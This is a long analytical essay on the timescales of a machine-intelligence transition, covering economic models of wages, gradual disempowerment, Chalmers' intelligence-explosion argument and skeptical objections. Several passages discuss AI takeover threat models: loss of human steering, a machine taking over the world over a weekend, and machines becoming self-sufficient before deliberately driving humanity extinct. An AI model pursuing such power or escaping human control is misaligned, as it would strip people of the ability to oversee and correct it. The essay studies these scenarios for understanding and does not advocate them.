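# Could machine intelligence make humanity obsolete within a century? The question of speed

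## The question and the four intervals it contains

On 1 April 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford University titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Computer scientists, economists and philosophers still argue about the underlying question of whether machines will take over the work of thinking and deciding from people, and if so, how soon. The machine-intelligence transition is the change from a world where humans do most of that work to one where machines do. Many people accept that this transition is possible but disagree about its speed by decades, and sometimes by centuries.

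Two 1999 books prompted the event. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for the blind, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had each argued that computers would outstrip people in the coming century. Engelbart (2000), *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list three days before the event. According to the announcement, the two books implied that researchers were striving, perhaps without realising it, to "render themselves obsolete". Kurzweil and Moravec spoke, as did Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process modelled on natural selection. Four panellists joined them: the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, the inventor of genetic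 programming, which evolves whole computer programs.

Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, written by an attendee, concluded that the speakers differed largely over the time frame and the danger. Nobody on the stage denied that intelligent machines would eventually be possible. Hofstadter himself was hardly an enthusiast. Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* described him in 1997 as a vocal critic of several major AI projects, and more than two decades after the symposium he admitted that the pace of progress had caught him off guard, in an interview quoted in the forum post *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*. But he did not want to spend the afternoon on whether a machine could be conscious, and he conceded that the panel's agreement was partly his own doing, since he had invited no serious doubters. According to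 another attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), he told the hall that he had stacked the deck. The agreement is therefore no evidence that such machines are possible, though it did make the disagreement about speed unusually easy to see.

Kurzweil based his argument on hardware. He claimed that by 2050, $1,000 would buy a computer at least as powerful as all the human brains on earth combined, according to Craig Kaplan's notes of the day in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). Holland replied that software had not kept pace with chips. He expected machine intelligence eventually, but not by 2100, and added that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them. Koza thought the problem was still a lack of computing power. He estimated that the brain has about 10^12 neural connections,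 each handling a signal in roughly a millisecond, which makes 10^15 operations a second. He called one second of this processing a "brain-second", and his evolved programs had begun to match human results only when he gave them between one and three brain-seconds of computing. All three expected machine intelligence, but their dates differed because they disagreed about what stood in the way.

### Kelly's answer to the title

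Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*, was the only speaker who set out to answer the question as worded, working backward through the six key words of the title.

To put "2100" in perspective, Kelly counted in generations of 25 years. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, or 400 generations. People had had the idea of robots for perhaps eight generations and had used electronic computers for two, and 2100 was four generations away. Kelly offered this as a scale for asking the question and said that it did not provide an answer. He expected "humanity" to become the great puzzle of the century, as machines took up one human activity after another and people wondered what they themselves were for. For "replace", he turned to biology, where one species rarely ousts another. New species mostly fit in among existing ones, and extinctions usually come from comets or from a species' own troubles.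 In his written version, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he explained that inventing a new niche is much easier than displacing the occupant of an old one.

He answered the title's question with "no way". Following Moravec, he treated "robots" as children of the human mind, whom their parents must train and then let go. The word "spiritual" led him to compare AI with contact with extraterrestrials. He pointed out that a pocket calculator already beat everyone in the room at arithmetic, and nobody felt threatened, because its kind of intelligence is so foreign. Under "will", he spoke of technology as though it had wants. He guessed that it tends towards doing whatever humans do, through a million specialised machines, which would leave people free to do anything they liked.

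Only one of the six words concerns time, and Kelly drew no conclusion from it. His "no way" rests on the rarity of replacement, so if the argument works for 2100, it works equally well for 2300. It also leaves open the possibility that a million specialist machines could together fill every niche people now occupy, without any one of them replacing humanity as one species ousts another. In the written version, Kelly responds to this by flatly denying that robots will be able, or want, to do everything humans do. His only support is that people will build them mostly for the work people dislike, which may be true of the first customers but doesn't establish what later ones will buy.

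### What "how fast?" can mean

The speakers at Stanford discussed more than one interval. Kurzweil, Holland and Koza argued about **arrival**, the interval from now until machines match people at nearly all intellectual work. The evidence on arrival consists of trends in what machines can do and in the resources behind them, along with the judgement of forecasters.

The announcement also mentioned "bootstrapping" and positive feedback, and remarked that computers were already helping researchers build the computers that would replace them. This feedback could drive a **takeoff**, the interval between machines matching people and far surpassing them. If machines can do AI research, they can work on their own successors, which may do the research better still. Whether this loop runs in months or decades depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and knowing when machines will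 first match people is little help in predicting that.

Moravec mostly discussed robots that vacuum floors, which belong to the **build-out**, the interval in which people and firms build, install and adopt capable machines until machines do most work, including physical work. In a talk partly preserved on organism.earth as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he observed that computers had begun to automate almost all informational tasks, but that robot-builders had been trying since the 1920s, without success, to automate cleaning, fetching and small repairs, for which employers pay very little. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a research robot, needed about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. The robot cleaners of the 1980s did better but still failed in the market, because a specialist had to map every room in advance and paying somebody the minimum wage to push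 a machine around was far cheaper. Moravec expected the robots to need several decades to mature. His example illustrates a general difficulty with the build-out, which is that a machine able to do a job may still not be worth installing.

Kelly, finally, denied that **displacement** would happen. This is the interval in which people lose their economic, practical or political role to machines. Displacement depends on law, ownership and many people's preference for a human nurse or judge, as well as on the machines. It could stop halfway, or never begin in some parts of life.

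### Two imagined histories

Two invented histories show how far these intervals can come apart. The dates in them are illustrations and carry no weight as forecasts.

Suppose Holland was right that the missing ingredient is theory. Through the 2070s, machines remain excellent assistants that cannot run a research project or a company unaided. In 2090 a laboratory finds the missing theory. By then the world is full of fast chips and well-made robots running mediocre software, so the new systems can use existing hardware. They begin working on their own design, and by 2092 the best human scientists can no longer follow what they do. Firms load the new software into robots already in their factories, and by 2105 machines do most work. Arrival has taken 64 years, takeoff two, and build-out fifteen.

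Suppose instead that machines match people at nearly all intellectual work in 2032. They then improve at a moderate rate and design good robots, but somebody still has to mine the copper, build the factories and power lines, obtain the licences, and persuade hospitals to replace working equipment. In 2050 software drafts nearly every contract and proves most new theorems, while electricians and roofers are better paid than ever. Machines do half of all physical work by 2070 and most work of every kind by 2095, so arrival takes six years and build-out takes 63.

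A person who expects the late-arrival history may call the transition fast, meaning the two years after 2090. A person who expects the early-arrival history may also call it fast, but with 2032 in mind. They would disagree about most other things, including what a child born in 2026 should train for. The early-arrival history also finishes ten years sooner, although its build-out is slower.

In practice, the intervals would overlap more than they do here. Firms buy machines that can do some tasks long before machines can do all of them. Moravec noted that by the 1960s driverless vehicles were carrying loads around factories along buried wires. Build-out can therefore start long before arrival, as can displacement in a particular trade, so adding the four intervals together would usually overstate the total time. The intervals also affect each other's length. Machines that do research still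 need chips and electricity, so a slow build-out could prolong a takeoff, while machines far more capable than people might design factories that can be built much faster. Displacement does not require a takeoff, because an employer may replace a worker with a machine that is cheaper but no more intelligent.

### Models, compute and doubling times

Most of the evidence about arrival and takeoff now comes from frontier AI models, which are those among the most capable in existence at the time. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude have been examples. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or more, and its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that engineers write by hand. A computer gives the model some text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. The computer repeats this an enormous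 number of times. In later rounds the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to success more likely.

Compute is the processing power available for training such models, running them, and testing new ideas about how to build them. Koza's brain-second was an early attempt to measure a mind in the same units.

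Many of these quantities grow by a percentage each year, so people usually describe their growth by its doubling time, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) for a yearly growth rate g. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so in a century it doubles a little more than four times and reaches about 19 times its original size. A quantity that doubles every 18 months doubles about 67 times in a century and grows by a factor of roughly 10^20.

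Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over long periods, as Kurzweil's claim about 2050 illustrates. Using Koza's figure of 10^15 operations a second for one brain, and assuming ten billion people, $1,000 must buy 10^25 operations a second. Moravec's robots in 2000 ran on about a billion instructions a second. If $1,000 bought roughly that much at the time, and if an instruction counts as an operation, computing per dollar has to grow by a factor of 10^16 in fifty years. That requires 53 doublings, or one every eleven months. With a doubling every 18 months, the pace against which Holland compared software, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten thousand brains in 2050 instead of ten billion, a difference of a factor of a million. Neither figure measures how good the software is, which was Holland's complaint.

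### Why a hundred years

A century from 2026 ends in 2126, long after the arrival dates in most current forecasts. A chip shortage that delayed progress by five years would ruin a prediction for 2030 but make almost no difference to one for 2126. To keep the transition out of the century, an obstacle has to last for generations, or several have to come one after another.

But a century is short compared with earlier economic transitions. Farming took thousands of years to spread across the inhabited world. Steam power and factories began to change Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, and a hundred years later most people elsewhere still worked the land. If machines spread through physical work no faster than industry spread through the world, the build-out could still be unfinished a century from now, even if arrival came next year.

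Holland's warning about thirty-year predictions applies even more to a hundred-year one, and nobody has the strong theory he asked for. But answering the question about a century doesn't require a specific date. An estimate that puts arrival between 2030 and 2070 is uncertain by forty years, yet it leaves at least 56 of the hundred years for everything that comes afterward, and the argument then depends on whether that is enough time.

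## What it would mean for humanity to be obsolete

People could become obsolete in at least five senses. Each kind of obsolescence has its own causes and could happen early, late or never.

**Outperformance** means that machines do every task better than any person does. An examiner could test for it by drawing tasks at random from the whole range of human work, giving them to both people and machines, and having judges score the results without knowing who produced them.

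**Wage obsolescence** means that most people cannot live on what their labour earns in an open market. Statisticians would see it in wage records once they excluded subsidies and any jobs that the law reserves for people.

**Machine self-sufficiency** means that machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about this milestone between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics. As a test, Cotra imagines that a plague kills everyone. Self-sufficient machines would keep the power plants running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz, turn it into chips and keep increasing in number.

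**Loss of steering** means that people no longer decide where civilisation goes. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether people can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Delegation alone does not count as a loss, since people routinely delegate decisions and can still take them back. The loss becomes permanent when there is no realistic way to restore that influence.

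**Replacement** means that people are gone, or nearly gone, and machines occupy the world in their place. A census would settle it.

Machines have outperformed chess players since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. People still play, and the best still earn a living because spectators pay to watch other people. Retired people produce little for the market, yet they own houses and savings and vote in large numbers, and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. So a group can keep power after it stops working. But retired people vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day, so they are weaker evidence about a whole population without work.

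People could also lose control while machines still depended on human labor. Lee thought an AI model could in principle run a society by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything those people did. He estimated that this would take tens of millions of people, and hoped they would not put up with it.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

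The economic case for wage obsolescence has four premises:

1. Machines can do any work that somebody would pay a person to do.
2. Firms can multiply the machines, so competition pushes the price of a machine-hour down towards the cost of building and running the machine.
3. Most buyers do not care whether a person or a machine does the work.
4. The cost of having a machine do an hour of a person's work eventually falls below the hourly wage on which a person can live.

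If all four hold, the machine's price becomes a ceiling on wages, and the ceiling ends up too low to live under.

The usual reply is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could write five reports, but the person could write only half a report. Both sides gain if the person cooks and swaps each meal for, say, two reports. The principle implies that people always have something to trade, however good the machines become.

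How much people earn this way depends on how many machines there are. While machines are scarce and reports sell for $10 each, an hour of machine time is worth $1,000, and using it to cook would cost $50 a meal. A person can then charge almost that much and earn nearly $100 an hour. Now suppose firms build machines until an hour of machine time costs $5. A machine-cooked meal then costs $0.25, so the person's two meals are worth $0.50. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking (an hour of writing reports would bring in five cents), and trade still benefits both sides. But a buyer who doesn't care who cooks won't pay more than $0.50 for that hour. A commenter under the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* pointed out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. The same commenter noted that around a fifth of people in Africa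 are undernourished today, even though the world is full of potential trading partners.

A wage of $0.50 need not mean starvation, because cheap machines make other things cheap as well. The cook in the example can still produce two meals an hour, provided the ingredients are affordable. The argument therefore depends on goods that machines cannot make plentiful, such as land and energy.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases its argument on this point, using a standard production function, Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c. Machines that can replace any worker count as labour. If a, b and c are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, and labour and capital grow 100-fold while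 land stays fixed, the wage falls to 63% of its former level, and technology has to improve by 58% to restore it.

Before the Industrial Revolution, population usually grew faster than technology improved, and most people lived near subsistence. Starvation put a floor under wages by reducing the number of workers. With machines in the labour market, wages can fall below subsistence, down to the cost of running a machine. The essay's guess is a one-in-three chance that this happens within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. Its long-run argument depends on innovation reaching physical limits, which it places far from the present economy. This supports the prediction that wages will fall in the very long run, but gives much less support for a date within the century, which depends on how quickly machines would exhaust the remaining improvements.

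### Horses, and two ways to escape their fate

Horses are the usual precedent for human obsolescence. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. A plough horse could still plough after the tractor arrived, and it must have had a comparative advantage in something, but its work was worth less than the cost of its hay and stabling, so farmers stopped breeding replacements.

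Horses had few skills to sell, whereas displaced weavers and typists could learn other trades. This has protected human wages for two centuries, but it offers no protection if machines can do the other trades too. A more durable difference is that horses owned nothing and had no say in how many of them there would be, whereas people own the machines and make the laws, at least at the start. People with shares in the machines could live on the income even if they could no longer earn wages. The horse is therefore a good precedent for wage obsolescence but a poor one for replacement.

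Ownership is one escape, and the other is work that customers value because a person does it, such as professional sport, live entertainment and companionship. If people spend a fifth of their income on services from other people, those workers receive about a fifth of that income, however productive the machines are. For such work to support nearly everybody, customers would need a strong preference for human service and money to pay for it, probably from owning machines or from the state. That preference may also weaken. The economist Pascual Restrepo argues against relying on this exception, noting that few parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch.

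### Two models of wages after full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small, unchanging tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and only people can do those above it. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can produce. While people are scarce, they concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do and earn a premium for them.

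The premium lasts as long as K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ), where K is capital, L is labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If capital is ten times labour, people lose the premium when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. Wages begin to fall sooner. In one illustration with strongly complementary tasks, they rise until machines can do about 80% of the work, and then fall by about 85%. A worker in such an economy would see pay rise for most of the process and could easily mistake this for a permanent trend.

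Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. They took the 20-year and 5-year horizons from a prediction that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

| Path | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise along with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
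| Aggressive | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The speed of automation matters even if some tasks always remain for people. Saving and investment add capital, which raises the value of the work left to people, while automation lowers it by crowding them into fewer tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks a year. Above that rate, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse. The outlook is worse if production also depends on a fixed resource. When minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even on the business-as-usual path, and labour loses its premium after 25. "Nostalgic"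 jobs, such as those of priests and judges, help sustain wages if society reserves enough of them for people.

In this collapse, the wage settles at about 36% of its starting level under the same simulation values, which would be painful in a rich country and deadly in a poor one. People in the model would earn exactly the same wage if machines could do nothing at all.

This helps explain why Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sounds more cheerful about a similar economy. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them.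 If only people could do some bottleneck job, its output would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and growth would stall. Ricardo's principle doesn't stop machines from taking over this work, because a large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price.

A worker in Restrepo's model earns the value of the compute a machine would need to do the same work, measured at whichever task would take the most compute. The cook who earned $0.50 at the stove instead of five cents at the keyboard is an example. Supplementary jobs that aren't automated pay less than this ceiling, because otherwise machines would take them over too.

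Labour's share of income falls towards zero because compute can keep growing while the number of human brains is fixed. Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how long this takes. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and cites estimates for one brain of between 10^15 and 10^18. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least several thousand times the capacity of all the computers. For labour's share to fall to 1%, compute has to grow to 99 times the human total, which takes between 20 and 30 doublings, or 40 to 60 years at one doubling every two years. Programs that do a person's work with less compute than a brain uses would shorten this time, perhaps drastically.

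Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than in an economy with no compute. Workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they would have produced in that economy, so employers have to pay them at least that much. Korinek and Suh's collapsed wage likewise equals the wage without automation. People who are used to working with machines could therefore still lose a great deal compared with today. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone have to bid against data centres for land, the guarantee for wages fails. Restrepo argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, but workers who own no land could be worse off.

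### Gradual disempowerment

Once income comes from ownership or from the state, it is only as safe as the institutions that protect it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, by being their workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. If machines take over those roles, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no machine seeks power.

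In the United States, wages make up around 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly employ people to produce what other people buy. Without wages or large-scale redistribution, most people could no longer afford what firms sell. Governments have depended on citizens to pay taxes and to staff armies and police forces, where they can refuse orders. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but ideas that machines spread among themselves could persist even if they ruined people.

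Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of the important decisions shrinks. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are producing more elaborate art than before while remaining marginal in the states around them. In the absolute form, people can no longer obtain land, energy or food, because machines outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* would count the relative form as a loss of steering if people had no realistic way back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason they might not have one: people who are never asked to make judgements lose the expertise and standing to contest the ones machines make, even though they can still vote.

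Kulveit and colleagues think that when one institution corrects another, the problem can move elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it repairs the economy but makes citizens dependent on the state. This gives the government power over citizens, who lose the influence they had when it needed their taxes.

Their best historical evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and tends to pay less attention to its citizens. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. But even Norway still needs Norwegian soldiers, nurses and civil servants, so the full claim remains untested.

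Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out resistance. In that argument, every feedback makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Many movements and conflicts in history have redirected a technology, and he expects the anticipation of powerful AI to provoke upheaval before the machines themselves do. His objection is a strong reason to doubt a smooth decline but a weaker reason to expect people to prevail, because conflict also gives each side a motive to hand more decisions to machines.

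*Gradual Disempowerment* also treats handing over decisions as a loss. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that machines that faithfully pursued human interests might give people more effective control over their circumstances. The post suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they appear, and rates gradual disempowerment about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve. *Gradual Disempowerment* also doesn't establish that people lose power when machines gain it, which Bales treats as a separate question in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. A competent adviser, for example, can gain influence without taking any from the client.

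In a reply in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors said that even a perfectly loyal AI for every person might not be enough. Several states in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because the diplomats might compete to make binding threats. He said he was uncertain and could change his mind depending on whether collective action problems become easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter together. Nobody has good evidence on this yet. It is fairly persuasive that people would lose influence by default, but the argument that they could not win it back depends on the answer.

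### Whether intelligence is a ladder

The abilities of people and machines don't fall on a single scale, though talk of machines "passing" people suggests they do. Korinek and Suh, drawing on Moravec, point out that seeing feels effortless because a large part of the brain is devoted to it, while a multiplication that takes a computer a single operation may take a brain the equivalent of billions. Similarly, Lee notes that dancing is comparatively easy for robots, while picking up an object without crushing it is hard.

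The objection is right that there will be no day on which machines outperform people in general. A system can far surpass every human mathematician and still be worse than a child at tying shoelaces. This is also a problem for Korinek and Suh, who place every task on a single scale of computation, though their scale at least measures difficulty for machines. Restrepo's argument still holds, because it gives each kind of work its own computing requirement and date of automation. It requires that every essential kind of work eventually become feasible to automate, in any order. An uneven order mostly affects the transition. The last people whose skills remain scarce could earn enormous premiums while their neighbours' wages fall, then lose those premiums suddenly when a machine learns their final task.

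### How far displacement could trail behind capability

Machines outperform people as soon as they become more capable, by definition, but wages can change before or after that point. In Korinek and Suh's 5-year path, wages collapse two years before machines can do everything. If the programs exist but compute is scarce, adjustment is gradual, and the 40 to 60 years estimated from Restrepo's figures become plausible for labour's share of income. Laws that reserve jobs for people could prolong the adjustment further, but the lost output would grow.

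Machines can become self-sufficient only once the necessary mines, factories and robots exist, as well as the software. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

Steering has no such physical schedule. A government could delegate its main decisions within one term of office, before machines could make them reliably, and a determined electorate could refuse for centuries. The blogger Zvi warns in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" may still mean a modest number of years. Formal authority is a poor guide to when the change has happened because the old offices can survive it, just as British officials still collect taxes in the King's name though Parliament sets them.

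Replacement would probably come last. Cotra thinks machines would have to be self-sufficient before they could deliberately drive humanity extinct, because until then they would be destroying their own workforce. A peaceful replacement, in which people had fewer children, would be slow on the scale of a century. If every woman from now on had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and after the four generations Kelly counted to 2100, hundreds of millions of people would remain.

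## Why showing that it is possible does not show when

People confuse three claims about machines that match human intelligence. The first is that such machines are possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or mathematics forbids them. The second is that they are feasible, meaning that people could build them with the data, computing power, money and knowledge they can obtain. The third is that they are likely by a particular date. Showing that they are feasible takes more evidence than showing that they are possible, and predicting a date takes still more. People could always see from birds that something heavier than air can fly. Leonardo da Vinci was drawing flying machines before 1500, but the Wright brothers didn't make a powered flight until 1903, once engines were light and powerful enough.

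Some of AI's harshest academic critics also distinguish between whether a human-like mind can be built and when it will be. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accuse the field of inferring from the idea that computation could explain human thought that engineers can build a human-like mind, and then assuming that it will inevitably arrive soon.

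### An argument with its time spans attached

The philosopher David Chalmers kept these claims apart more carefully than most. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

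1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which still comes to centuries, perhaps with one more added, so an AI++ built in 2300 would satisfy the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, contrasts this timescale with the scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. The argument does not support a change that fast.

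Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. Someone who expects a lasting worldwide ban can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect none of its predictions to come true by 2126.

Chalmers gives different reasons for thinking that each step can happen and for thinking that it will happen within the stated span.

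| Step | Why it can happen | Why it would happen in that span |
|---|---|---|
| To AI, within centuries | The brain is a machine, and evolution produced it | Scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines |
| From AI to AI+, within decades | Engineers can improve most methods of making software | New computing products have always become obsolete quickly |
| From AI+ to AI++, within decades | Better designers can design still better designers | AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain |

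The reasons in the right-hand column are much weaker. They are mostly extrapolations from past progress. The final step of the formal argument also omits "soon after", which Chalmers restores with the extra premise about fast hardware.

That step also depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural threat to this thesis. If a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never gets much above 21%, however fast the improvements come.

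AI also leads to AI+ only if its makers used a method they can extend. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron is a clear way to show that AI is possible, but beyond a certain point, making the simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers replies that simulated brains could run faster, work in large groups and help researchers find a method that can be extended. This is plausible, but finding that method would add an unknown amount of time.

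His own dates don't come from the argument. In 2010 he gave a probability of more than one half to human-level AI before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he put little trust in forecasts based on hardware. The argument also has no premise about deploying AI widely or replacing human workers, so AI++ could exist in laboratories while people still worked as plumbers.

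### What the existence of brains leaves open

The case that machine intelligence is possible rests on the fact that some physical objects, brains, already think. If the brain is a system of parts that obey physical laws, and if people can simulate such a system closely enough, the simulation will behave intelligently. Anyone who rejects this must hold either that something non-physical affects behaviour and nobody can reproduce its effect, or that the simulation will always be beyond human means. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, finds little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour, but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

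Another part of the argument from evolution is that people, who have foresight, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution, which has none. But life has existed for roughly four billion years, so "much faster" could mean 4,000 years if people work a million times faster than evolution, or 400 years if they work ten million times faster. The argument also doesn't account for luck. Even if intelligence arose through an extraordinarily rare accident, anyone wondering about it would be living on a planet where that accident had happened.

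Even someone with no doubt that human-level machine intelligence is possible cannot infer that it will come soon. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), for example, Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain within about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they did not. His estimate varied by as much as three hundred years depending on the route alone.

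The opposite mistake is to treat suspicion of early dates as evidence for late ones. The Scientific American column *In the Year 9595* placed human-level AI centuries away and expressed distrust of prophets who expect the greatest event in history within their own lifetimes. Such timing is a good reason to suspect wishful thinking, but discarding the wishful forecasts gives no reason to prefer 2525 to 2060.

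### What the objections attack

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onward, made two objections. The first was that human thought does not consist of following rules for manipulating symbols. As Chalmers points out, this leaves room for machines that work in some other way, such as networks of simple units, so it applies only to one method. The second was that a first step need not be progress toward the goal, just as someone who climbs a tree gets nearer to the moon but will never reach it by climbing taller trees.

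That warning is about dates. Impressive early results don't imply an early finish, because the method behind them may have a limit. The warning doesn't support a late finish either. People reached the moon by rocket in 1969, and the record of tree-climbing would not have helped anyone predict the year.

A forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, applies the same warning to language models. It lists six problems, including hierarchical planning, continual learning and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. If that is right, human-level AI will not arrive until these problems are solved, and the post concedes that it is hard to predict when basic research will solve them. The list makes the objection testable, since a measured gain in reliability would count as progress.

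In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that computers will never be able to match human intelligence. They accept that the brain is physical, but argue that it is a complex system whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture well enough, and that computers can only run mathematical models. Their argument is weak where it assumes that a machine must model the brain to match what people do, since chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling them. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a battlefield. Their argument then depends on how far machines can go outside closed worlds, which experience with machines can test.

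The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object on different grounds, holding that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That is also the right measure here, because a typist replaced by a machine loses the same wage whether or not the machine understands the letter.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts objections of this sort by the limit they assert. An objection may claim that a task is uncomputable, that it needs an impossible amount of computation, that it cannot be learned from any realistic amount of data, that the model is too limited to represent the solution, or that language is not a computational process at all. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of arguments, including several that sound like claims of impossibility,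 are about the limits of learning from data. They are therefore claims about what one method can feasibly do, and a method that learned more from less data would answer them.

### The claim that learning a mind is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues make the most ambitious argument against feasibility. They claim to prove mathematically that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the work required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing can keep up.

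In the AI-by-Learning problem, a learning method receives a size limit K and examples of situations paired with human behaviour. It has to find a program no longer than K that chooses suitable behaviour more often than random guessing would. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d, where n is the size of the problem. The method does not have to succeed every time.

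The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which a computer scientist had already shown to be intractable. The solver gets a set of examples and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, one could solve this problem quickly by giving the method the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat the coin. Since the problem is intractable, the fast method cannot exist.

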